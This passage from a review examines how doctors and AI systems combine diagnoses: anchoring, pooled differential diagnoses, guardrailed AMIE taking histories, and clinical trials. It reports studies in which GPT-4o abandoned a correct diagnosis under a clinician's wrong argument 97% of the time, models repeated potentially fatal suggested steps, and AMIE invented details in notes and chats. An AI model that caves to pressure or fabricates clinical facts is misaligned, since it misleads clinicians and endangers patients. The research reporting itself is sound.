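Because of the copying, the synthesis can credit a diagnosis to both doctor and AI when only the doctor came up with it. The copied diagnosis adds no information, like the second flag based on the same evidence in the example by Amin and colleagues. But the doctor can't see on the screen that it was copied, and would naturally take it as confirmation.

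Neither order gave the doctor two independent opinions. The first assessments might be independent if the software sent the case to the AI in a separate session, without the doctor's answers, and withheld the result until the doctor had committed to a diagnosis. The later synthesis could still be biased towards one side, but the doctor would have the AI's original list to check it against.

The trial did not directly measure how far the AI's answers anchored the doctors. Anchoring might explain why seeing the AI's opinion first led to better final diagnoses and next steps. If the AI is better than the doctor on average, a doctor who is pulled towards its answers will usually improve, but the same pull would do harm when the AI is wrong.

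### How a doctor's opinion steers the model

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied on a larger scale how a clinician's input affects an AI's answers. They used 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each version diagnosed each case 20 times under three conditions: with the case alone, with an expert's differential diagnosis and next steps added, or with flawed input added. To make the flawed input, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with mistakes that an inexperienced doctor might make. They always asked the models for an independent analysis.

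Expert input raised the models' chance of including the correct diagnosis in their lists by an average of 20.4 percentage points, while flawed input lowered it by an average of 5.4 points. Comparing these averages overstates the benefit of sharing an opinion with the AI. The expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis, so the models could gain by copying it, and a doctor learns little from a model that repeats what the doctor wrote. The 5.4-point loss occurred when the doctor had missed the diagnosis, which is when a second opinion is most needed.

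The loss varied greatly between models. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often after flawed input, while the change for Gemini 3 Pro was close to zero. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with its reasoning mode off and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. The copying that Everett and colleagues saw therefore depended partly on the model they used. Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o real doctors' answers from that trial. Its list shared at least three diagnoses with the doctor's in 79.4% of runs that included the doctor's answers in the input, compared with 8.3% of runs that did not.

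Models repeated dangerous suggestions as well. Clinicians used a World Health Organization scale to rate how much harm each flawed next step could do. On average, a model repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, but only 5.3% in more than half the runs. A hospital could therefore run the model many times and keep only the recommendations that recur in most runs. Lopez and colleagues found that this filter kept about 73% of the expert's helpful steps. It worked less well for GPT-4o, which repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in most of its runs.

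In a further experiment, each model chose a final diagnosis and a simulated doctor then argued for a different one. GPT-4o switched every time the doctor argued for the correct diagnosis, but it also switched 97% of the time when its own diagnosis was correct and the doctor argued for a plausible but wrong alternative. Its agreement after such an argument therefore gives a doctor little evidence that the diagnosis is right. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis only 6–7% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction only 26–28% of the time. This makes it better suited to giving a separate second opinion than to discussing a case.

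Doctors can reduce the steering by admitting doubt. The researchers told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in the input that the doctor was not confident in the reasoning. This restored the correct diagnoses that flawed input had removed, and the models still benefited from expert input. However, it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

All of this concerns the models' output. Lopez and colleagues did not test whether doctors who read the steered answers made worse decisions.

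### Wrong advice from an AI or a colleague

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested how doctors respond to bad advice from ChatGPT. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose whether to read ChatGPT's recommendations. One group was given sound recommendations for every case. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

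The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with partly flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The physician's top choice was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Half of the second group's cases came with sound advice, so the flawed advice presumably lowered scores on the other half by more than these averages suggest.

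These results show that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice, even when they have training in AI. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors do worse with an unreliable AI than with none. Part of the 14-point difference may come from help that the second group did not get, rather than from harm caused by the errors. The errors were also far more frequent than a good model's would be, so the trial measures how vulnerable doctors are to errors, not how much harm to expect in practice.

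Gaube and colleagues (2021) found in *Do as AI say* that doctors also follow bad advice attributed to human colleagues. In their experiment, radiologists and physicians in internal and emergency medicine made diagnoses after reading accurate or inaccurate advice. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI or a human. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate, and the other physicians about 38% better. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to their accuracy.

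The objection seems right but incomplete. A hospital that bans AI because doctors sometimes follow its mistakes should be equally worried about informal consultations with colleagues. But a colleague's mistake affects only the few patients they discuss, while a flaw in a popular model can affect patients in many hospitals at once. On the other hand, a hospital can estimate how often a model is wrong by running it on hundreds of past cases, which would be hard to do with a colleague. The practical questions are how often each adviser is wrong and whether the doctor can recognize the mistakes.

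Some evidence suggests that doctors can get better at telling when a model is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports on a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on the average judgment of three other LLMs. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings may work less well for natural errors than for inserted ones, because the other models may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

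### An agent for rare hormone disorders

The vignettes in the American trials left out exceedingly rare diseases, which doctors have the least experience diagnosing. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, built an agent called PULSE with such diseases in mind. An agent is an LLM that works through several steps and uses outside tools. PULSE proposes diagnoses in eight separate rounds and merges them into ten candidates. For each candidate, it retrieves up to 20 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and summarises what is relevant to the patient. It then gives one main diagnosis and three alternatives. Like DeepRare, it may need few local patient records.

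The researchers tested PULSE on 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders, all with confirmed diagnoses. Pooling cases in this way lets researchers calculate an error rate across dozens of rare diseases, even with only a few cases of each. However, that rate is an average and does not show how well the system handles any particular disease.

Huang and colleagues compared two workflows. In the serial one, five junior specialists made their own diagnoses, then read PULSE's output and revised them. In the concurrent one, three other junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) had PULSE's output from the start.

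| Who made the diagnosis | Main diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| Residents alone | 23% |
| Junior specialists alone | 35% |
| Junior specialists, PULSE afterwards | 48–56% |
| Junior specialists, PULSE from the start | 45–60% |
| Residents, PULSE from the start | 49–62% |
| PULSE alone | 57% |
| One senior specialist alone | 66% |

Both workflows helped a great deal. None of the serial users did better than PULSE alone, but the best of the concurrent users did, by about four cases out of 82. The difference and the group are both too small to show complementarity. A resident with PULSE came close to the senior specialist, but the study included only one senior specialist, so the comparison is weak evidence about senior specialists in general.

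The two workflows differed more in how closely the doctors followed PULSE. Among serial users, whether the doctor's main diagnosis was correct correlated strongly with whether PULSE's was (0.72 to 0.88). Among the specialists who had PULSE from the start, the correlation was only 0.29 to 0.60. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the first opinion a doctor sees were always the strongest anchor. Perhaps doctors who have just struggled with a hard case are more willing to accept an answer, or perhaps these few doctors differed in temperament. Either way, having the doctor go first does not guarantee an independent final decision.

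Huang and colleagues also grouped the cases by how common the disease was. Without AI, the junior specialists' accuracy fell as diseases became rarer, to 25.6% for those affecting fewer than 1 person in 100,000. PULSE's estimated decline was similar. With each step to a rarer group, the odds of a correct diagnosis fell by an estimated 22% for PULSE and 31% for the junior specialists. The researchers describe PULSE as comparatively insensitive to rarity because its decline was not statistically significant. But PULSE gave only one answer per case, so its estimate is less precise, and the test could easily have missed a real decline.

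In the serial workflow, PULSE improved the specialists' accuracy at every level of rarity. For diseases affecting between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 people, the five specialists gained between 10 and 35 percentage points. For the rarest diseases, all five ended up between 46.7% and 50%, although they had started far apart. Huang and colleagues call this a "stabilizing equalizer", but the specialists may mostly have adopted PULSE's answers when they knew little themselves. Doing so would improve their accuracy as long as PULSE was more accurate than they were, but they would have struggled to catch its errors.

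*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* suggests that this risk is real. When the LLM's response was biased, physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The estimate of the effect is extremely imprecise, so the study cannot establish how large the risk is.

PULSE tended to choose rarer or more elaborate diagnoses than the evidence supported, and it suggested cancer too readily. For example, it could attribute high blood calcium to a tumour when the cause was immobility. Doctors could learn to watch for these errors. The 82 cases were all difficult, so they do not show how often PULSE would suggest a rare disease for a patient with a common one. In an ordinary clinic, where most patients have common conditions, this tendency could lead to many unnecessary tests.

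## Pooling the diagnoses of several doctors and several models

In the trials described so far, a doctor read the AI's output and decided how to use it. Alternatively, doctors and models can each write a differential diagnosis without seeing anyone else's, and software can combine the lists using a fixed rule. This prevents doctors from neglecting the AI's answer and models from copying the doctor's.

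*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested such a rule on answers from the Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx), an online platform where doctors post vignettes for other doctors to solve. An editorial board checks each vignette and its correct answer before anyone attempts it. The researchers used 2,133 vignettes and 40,762 differential diagnoses from 3,669 doctors. More than half were still in training, but they were about as accurate as the senior doctors. The researchers also asked five language models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2) for their five most probable diagnoses for each vignette. They then formed the groups by combining these separate answers.

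### From free text to one ranked list

One doctor may write "heart attack" and another "myocardial infarction", and a vote-counting rule has to treat these as the same answer. In an earlier study of doctors only, *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019), people matched the answers by hand. Zöller and colleagues automated this step with SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that lists a code and synonyms for each of more than 83,000 disorders.

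The software first standardized the wording of each answer, for example by turning plurals into singulars, and looked for an entry with exactly the same words. It found one for 84% of the doctors' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, it chose the entry closest in meaning. When the researchers tested this second method on answers that had an exact match, it chose the same entry 99.4% of the time. Answers without an exact match were presumably harder to place, so the error rate for them may be higher.

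The software then scores each diagnosis. First place on a list earns 1 point, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on. Each doctor or model also has a weight, and

score of a diagnosis = sum over all members of (weight × 1/rank).

The researchers set the weights on one fifth of the vignettes and tested the rule on the other four fifths, repeating this with different splits. Every member starts with a weight of 1. After each vignette, a member who was right gains weight equal to the fraction of the group that was wrong. In a group of three, the only member to get a case right gains 2/3, and if all three are right, nobody gains weight. Each model had its own weight, but all doctors shared one because many had solved too few vignettes for a separate estimate.

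One Human Dx vignette describes a 40-year-old woman with two weeks of worsening chest pain, a cough, fever and breathlessness. She wheezes, her X-ray is normal, and her history includes recent construction in Ohio. Suppose two doctors, each with a weight of 1, and a model with a weight of 1.2 give the following answers.

| Diagnosis | Doctor A | Doctor B | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histoplasmosis | 2nd: 0.5 | 2nd: 0.5 | 2nd: 0.6 | 1.6 |
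| Pneumonia | 1st: 1.0 | not listed | 3rd: 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Bronchitis | not listed | not listed | 1st: 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Pericarditis | not listed | 1st: 1.0 | not listed | 1.0 |

The group's top diagnosis is histoplasmosis, a fungal infection that people can catch from disturbed soil, although neither doctor nor the model ranked it first.

### What each addition brings

The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was among the top five. The figures for models come from the study's preprint, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2024). The figures for mixed groups are ranges. The lower end is the accuracy of the group's doctors alone or its models alone, whichever was higher, and the mixed group exceeded it. The upper end is a rough calculation of how often at least one of the combined lists contained the correct diagnosis, since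 the rule cannot produce a diagnosis that is on none of the lists.

| Group | Correct diagnosis in the top five |
|---|---|
| One doctor | 51% |
| Five doctors | 78% |
| Weakest model (Llama 2) | 45% |
| Best model (Claude 3 Opus) | 65% |
| Five models | 72% |
| One doctor and the best model | 65–76% |
| Five doctors and the best model | 78–85% |

One doctor and one model together did better than either alone. In experiments, people using AI do not, on average, achieve this complementarity. Adding a model also helped groups of doctors, and adding either of the two best models helped more than adding another doctor. Even adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than the average doctor, usually helped slightly.

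Adding a doctor helped every model, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. The gain was smallest for the best model. All five models date from 2023 or early 2024, so one average doctor may add less to a current model.

Pooling the five models made the correct diagnosis more likely to appear in the top five, but the first diagnosis on the list was correct in 48% of cases, compared with 49% for Claude 3 Opus alone. A pool of models is therefore more useful for reminding a doctor of possibilities than for naming one disease. An earlier study, *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), tested pooled models on 200 Human Dx vignettes.

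### Why different errors matter

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If the three always err on the same questions, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and adding the second and third judges doesn't improve accuracy. If their errors overlap on as few questions as possible, the majority can be right 90% of the time.

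Pooling has an additional advantage when the diagnosis is open-ended rather than a yes-or-no question. Because there are thousands of possible wrong answers, they tend to scatter across many diseases, while the correct answers all name the same one. The correct diagnosis can therefore get the most votes without a majority.

Doctors and models made different errors. When a model's list lacked the correct diagnosis, a single doctor had it in 30–38% of cases, depending on the model, most often at the top of the doctor's list. When a doctor missed the correct diagnosis, a model had it in 31–51% of cases. Models agreed with each other more than with doctors, especially when they were wrong. This may be why five pooled doctors outperformed five pooled models.

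### Do human errors stay different once people use AI?

The rule works best if the members answer separately. In *Hybrid Collective Intelligence for Decision Support in Complex Open-Ended Domains*, the concept paper for the project behind this research, Trianni, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) stress the need for diverse answers to avoid herding. If doctors consult the model before they vote, its opinion may count twice, much as overlapping evidence can in Bayes' rule. Huang and colleagues found that specialists sometimes dropped a correct diagnosis for PULSE's wrong one, and a vote cast after such a change repeats the AI's error.

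Two field experiments tested whether this happens to beginners. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 576 medical trainees at a teaching hospital in China and taught them to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans, using a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. The trainees then classified 30 scans as benign or malignant. Surgery had confirmed the cancers, and three years without significant change had confirmed the benign cases. The AI marked the suspicious spot and gave several measurements and a probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83%).

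In the first experiment, 336 trainees had the AI during the workshop, during the test, during both or not at all. The researchers calculated how often a majority of three trainees from the same group would be right, and how often that majority would be right if the trainees' errors were independent.

| When trainees had the AI | One trainee | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent |
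|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Test only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Trainees who had the AI only in the workshop became more accurate, but their majority vote fell 6.4 points short of the independent benchmark, compared with 5.1 points for trainees who never had the AI. Training with the AI seems to have led them to make some of the same mistakes. Having the AI during the test cut the shortfall to about 2 points. When trainees had the AI in both phases, the majority vote of three trainees was right more often than the AI, though 30 scans are too few to be sure of this.

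One reason may be that the trainees did not simply copy the AI. Those who had it only during the test gave a different answer from the AI's on 23% of the scans it got right and 67% of those it got wrong. Some of the shared errors probably came from difficult scans that misled nearly everyone, and the AI could have corrected many of these errors. The remaining errors would then vary more from trainee to trainee.

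This group was more accurate overall and raised fewer false alarms than trainees without AI, but it caught only 71% of the cancers, against 79%. A hospital that cares most about missed cancers might prefer the trainees without AI, despite their lower accuracy. Trainees who had the AI in both phases did not have this problem.

In the second experiment, one group of trainees had the AI for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. On the last 15, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had it, and their majority decision was right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1%. Using the AI had apparently taught them something that lasted at least another 15 scans. The trainees could see the whole scan beside the AI's estimate, and the best performers won money, so they could think for themselves and had a reason to. He and colleagues caution that the results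 may not carry over to experts or to generative AI.

### Experienced doctors after AI

Pooling also needs doctors who can still diagnose well without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software highlights possible polyps, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the change −10.5 to −1.6 percentage points).

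A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study cannot establish that AI caused it. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the AI and 27.2% after losing it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% afterwards, but the lasting gain was not significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

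The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, close to the fall seen in Poland. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Both studies measured how much doctors found but not whether they had started to miss the same things, which would matter more for pooling.

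### Where a pooled diagnosis falls short

Human Dx vignettes are not a fair sample of patients. Editors may favour instructive cases and so leave out many routine ones and perhaps the rarest and hardest. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the gains they measured as a likely upper bound for clinical practice. They also studied only diagnosis, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* points out that a correct diagnosis does not guarantee the best treatment. Choosing a treatment also involves deciding how much discomfort or cost a patient should accept, which pooled diagnoses cannot settle.

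Pooling works better with little data than a predictor trained on local patients, because the rule needs no past cases of the disease. Setting the weights does require a record of past performance, but mixed groups generally beat single doctors and models even with equal weights. Rare diseases pose a different problem, because only one member of the group may have heard of the correct diagnosis, and the rule doesn't account for that member's specialist knowledge. If Doctor B, as the specialist, had put histoplasmosis first and the other two had put pneumonia first without listing histoplasmosis, pneumonia would have won by 2.2 points to 1.

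A pooled list also comes without reasons. In the Ohio example, Doctor A can explain why pneumonia seemed likely, but nobody has argued that histoplasmosis is the best explanation of the woman's symptoms. A doctor still has to examine that answer before treating her. Zöller and colleagues propose testing whether pooled lists help the doctor responsible for the final diagnosis. But that doctor would again be reading advice, and could ignore it or follow it too readily.

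They also mention a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a doctor and a group of models diagnose separately, and the hospital asks a second doctor only if the two disagree or the first doctor is unsure. This would save most of the cost of consulting five doctors about every patient. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares such trees with the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice, and concludes that combining independent judgments is more accurate.

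## AI takes the patient's history and a physician decides

The vignettes in these trials consisted of facts that a clinician had already gathered. In a clinic, gathering those facts is a large part of the job. A patient who comes in about a rash may not mention that she has been short of breath since the morning unless somebody asks. Google has tested a design in which an LLM asks the questions, and a physician reads the answers and decides what to do.

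In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Google's AI system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviewed actors playing patients in 159 scenarios and diagnosed them more accurately than primary care physicians did. Both used text chat, which is not how physicians usually see patients. Regulators generally require a licensed professional to be responsible for individual diagnoses and treatment plans, so a clinic could not let AMIE advise patients on its own. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues therefore built guardrailed AMIE, a version that takes the history but leaves the advice to a physician (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025).

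### Separating the interview from the advice

Guardrailed AMIE consists of several agents that run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model. The first agent interviews the patient in three phases. It begins with broad questions about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses and family history, and updates a summary after each answer. Once it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis, it asks narrower questions to tell the candidate diseases apart. This second phase ends when its confidence in a diagnosis is high or it reaches a limit on the number of turns. Finally, it reads its summary back to the patient, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

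A second agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. It looks for individual medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis or recommendation (such as a drug, test or referral) tailored to that patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. The researchers added this check because worried patients ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one even when instructed not to. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

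A third agent then writes a SOAP note, a standard medical record in four parts: what the patient reported (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and plan. The physician sees the note and the draft message beside the full transcript, on a screen that the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

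Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight, because the physician can review the interview later instead of being present for it. The alternative is to supervise the chat as it happens. With Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes, so Mo can only serve as many patients as the doctors on duty can follow.

The design does not let the AI advise the patient, but the AI still diagnoses. By the second phase of the interview, it has a list of candidate diseases and chooses its questions to fit them. The physician then reads the AI's diagnosis before forming one, like the first-opinion doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues. The physician still controls what the patient is told and is accountable for it. Whether that makes the physician legally liable for an error is a separate question.

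### Sixty simulated patients

To test the design, Vedadi and colleagues had actors play 60 scenarios three times each, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who often work under a physician's supervision. The 40 comparison clinicians worked under the same restrictions as the AI: they interviewed by text, gave no individual advice, and wrote a note and a draft message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview, and another 19 rated the quality of all of this work.

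| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| First diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

An AI grader scored the diagnoses against the scenarios' answers, and the independent physicians also rated AMIE's diagnoses higher. By the rater's judgment, none of AMIE's replies "definitely" contained advice, while 15% of the physicians' consultations did. These advice figures are less reliable than the diagnosis ratings because only one rater judged each conversation, and when three raters labelled earlier AMIE dialogues, they agreed on only 80% of the turns.

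The comparison is unfair to the clinicians, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Medical students often learn to link each question to a possible diagnosis, and practising physicians are used to telling patients what they think. In this study, clinicians had to withhold their opinions while working by text chat, with no training in the procedure. One told a patient that blood tests were on the way before the reviewer had approved any. The list of warning symptoms was also longer than a good clinician would be expected to cover. The researchers conclude that the study "likely underestimates clinicians' capabilities" and call the procedure AI-centric. I read the table as evidence that AMIE is good at a job designed for AI, but a clinic can learn little from it about how AMIE compares with an ordinary visit.

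Physicians took about 40% less time to review one of AMIE's cases than physicians in the earlier AMIE study took to complete a full text consultation. The same caution applies here, because the figure comes from two separate experiments and typing may be a slow way for a physician to see a patient. Physicians took slightly longer to review AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE's notes were longer.

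### Many edits, little improvement

Across all three groups, the reviewing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit 40% of the sections they read. They saw such a reason in half of AMIE's plans and 45% of its messages to patients.

The independent raters found no significant improvement from this work. For AMIE's cases, edits improved the diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. The same reviewers improved the diagnoses in 20% of the primary care physicians' cases. Regression towards the mean may explain some of that contrast, because a list that starts good has more room to get worse. Still, the physician and AI together did no better on diagnosis than the AI's draft, and possibly slightly worse. The raters considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases. In most of the others, they thought the reviewer should have edited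 the message differently.

The raters' verdict is only an opinion, though. Reviewers often added a test, a warning about when to seek urgent care or a referral to hospital, and physicians disagree about when these are necessary. The reviewers were also writing for several readers, including the patient, the next doctor and whoever handles the billing. Their objective was again unclear, because nobody had told them which reader mattered most.

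Edits did help with plain factual errors. About 12.5% of AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details, compared with 14% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 21% for the primary care physicians. In one case, AMIE left out pain in the upper right abdomen and so underestimated the likelihood of an inflamed gallbladder. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected such mistakes, which they could do because they had the transcript. The strongest reason to have a physician approve each message may be to catch rare but dangerous errors, but 60 scenarios are too few to measure that benefit.

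### One hundred patients in Boston

The actors in the simulated study knew what was supposed to be wrong with them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE on real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for both studies.

Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. The clinic then sent the transcript and a summary to the physician or nurse practitioner who would see them. Unlike in asynchronous oversight, this version of AMIE presented possible diagnoses to patients as topics to raise at the visit, and every patient then saw a clinician, in person or by video, who could take the history again.

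Another physician watched each chat live on a shared screen and had to stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. One hundred patients completed a chat, and the supervising physicians did not stop any of these chats.

They did step in to make corrections. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, which summarises the version later published in *The Lancet*, reports that AMIE made up a statement in one chat and that clinical information was added to five others. A doctor also rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious. Guardrailed AMIE should have withheld that possibility from the patient until a physician had reviewed it.

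It is encouraging that none of the 100 chats had to be stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be about 3 in 100. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, anyone with a mental health complaint, and anyone clinic staff had already judged to need emergency care. Participants had to have a single complaint, English as their main language, and a laptop or desktop computer. They tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. No participant turned out to need emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency, which is probably the most dangerous thing for it to miss.

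Ninety-eight of the patients attended their appointment. Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had included that diagnosis in its list of up to seven candidates in 90% of cases, in its top three in 75%, and in first place in 56%. These figures count near misses as correct. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it depended on a clinician's judgment. Many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list before making that judgment, which may also have inflated the figures somewhat.

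Physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and more cost-effective.

The clinicians had AMIE's transcript, so the study did not compare AI with unaided clinicians. It also cannot show whether the transcript helped them, because it had a single arm, with every patient using AMIE and no comparison group. In 16 of the 60 surveys, the clinician had not had a chance to read the transcript. In the other 44, clinicians found it helpful for preparing in 33 cases, and in 57% of the 44 they thought it might have changed what they did. These are impressions, and nobody knows what the same clinicians would have decided without the transcript.

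### What the clinicians had and AMIE lacked

The clinicians could examine the patient, hear the tone of an answer and look up years of medical records, while AMIE had only what the patient typed. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this is why AMIE kept a longer list of possible diagnoses, and why its plans were less practical and cost more. AMIE was right to keep more possibilities open when it had less information, but ruling out each one takes tests.

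Simulated studies can miss this difference. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE planned care over several simulated visits, and physicians did not do better than it on any aspect of the plans. Physicians in a simulation don't already know the patient, and they aren't working in a clinic whose waiting times and equipment they know. The Boston physicians' advantage may have come partly from this kind of knowledge.

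Developers can close some of the gap. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) describes a version that holds live video consultations with simulated patients. Access to medical records would probably help too, but the system still could not do a physical examination, such as pressing on a sore abdomen.

### What a physician can correct when the AI chose the questions

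*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes two ways an AI interview can lose a patient's concern. The summary may leave out something the patient mentioned, or the AI may never ask about it. A physician with the transcript can correct the first error, as the reviewers did in the simulated study. The second is much harder to notice, because a transcript can look complete even when the AI skipped a question. Recruiters who rely on AI interviews with applicants have the same problem.

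If the AI fails to ask a question under asynchronous oversight, the physician has to think of it and arrange to speak to the patient, which uses up the time the design was meant to save. Some reviewers told Vedadi and colleagues that the screen did not give them flexible enough ways to do this. In Boston, the clinician could ask the patient directly. But clinicians there said their visits shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and someone who is checking a history may be less likely to notice that part of it is missing.

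The way AMIE chooses questions could make this worse. Brodeur and colleagues examined its internal reasoning and found that its confidence rose during a conversation whether or not it was heading for the right diagnosis. Further questions improved AMIE's list of possible diagnoses only in successful conversations, where the list was already much more accurate after the first exchange. The researchers compare this to premature closure, a doctor's tendency to stop looking once one diagnosis seems to fit. It is a particular concern for guardrailed AMIE, which uses its own confidence to decide when to stop asking questions, although the researchers studied a different version.

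AI questioning can also bring out concerns that the usual process missed. Two patients in Boston had to leave the study when the chat revealed that they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem rather than the complaint in their records. To find out which effect is larger, Sorin and Klang propose asking patients separately, before the interview, what they want to discuss. Researchers could then check whether each concern came up in the chat, reached the summary and received attention at the visit.

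In the largest trial in the review, a chatbot called PreA interviewed patients before specialist visits at two centres in China, and a comparison group went without it. The researchers analysed results from 2,069 participants. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes without it, and PreA users also found it easier to communicate with the specialist. They had first spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so the total time was longer. The specialists also received PreA's suggested diagnoses and tests, so it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the questions.

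## AI checks the clinician's notes in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, a clinician examines the patient and types up the visit, and an LLM checks the record as the clinician writes it. This reverses the order used with guardrailed AMIE, where the LLM goes first and a physician corrects its work.

Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They treat patients of all ages, often with no specialist to ask. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how one of them, Vyonne Njeri, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold, but the AI tool displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist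 later confirmed a heart defect.

### When an alert appears

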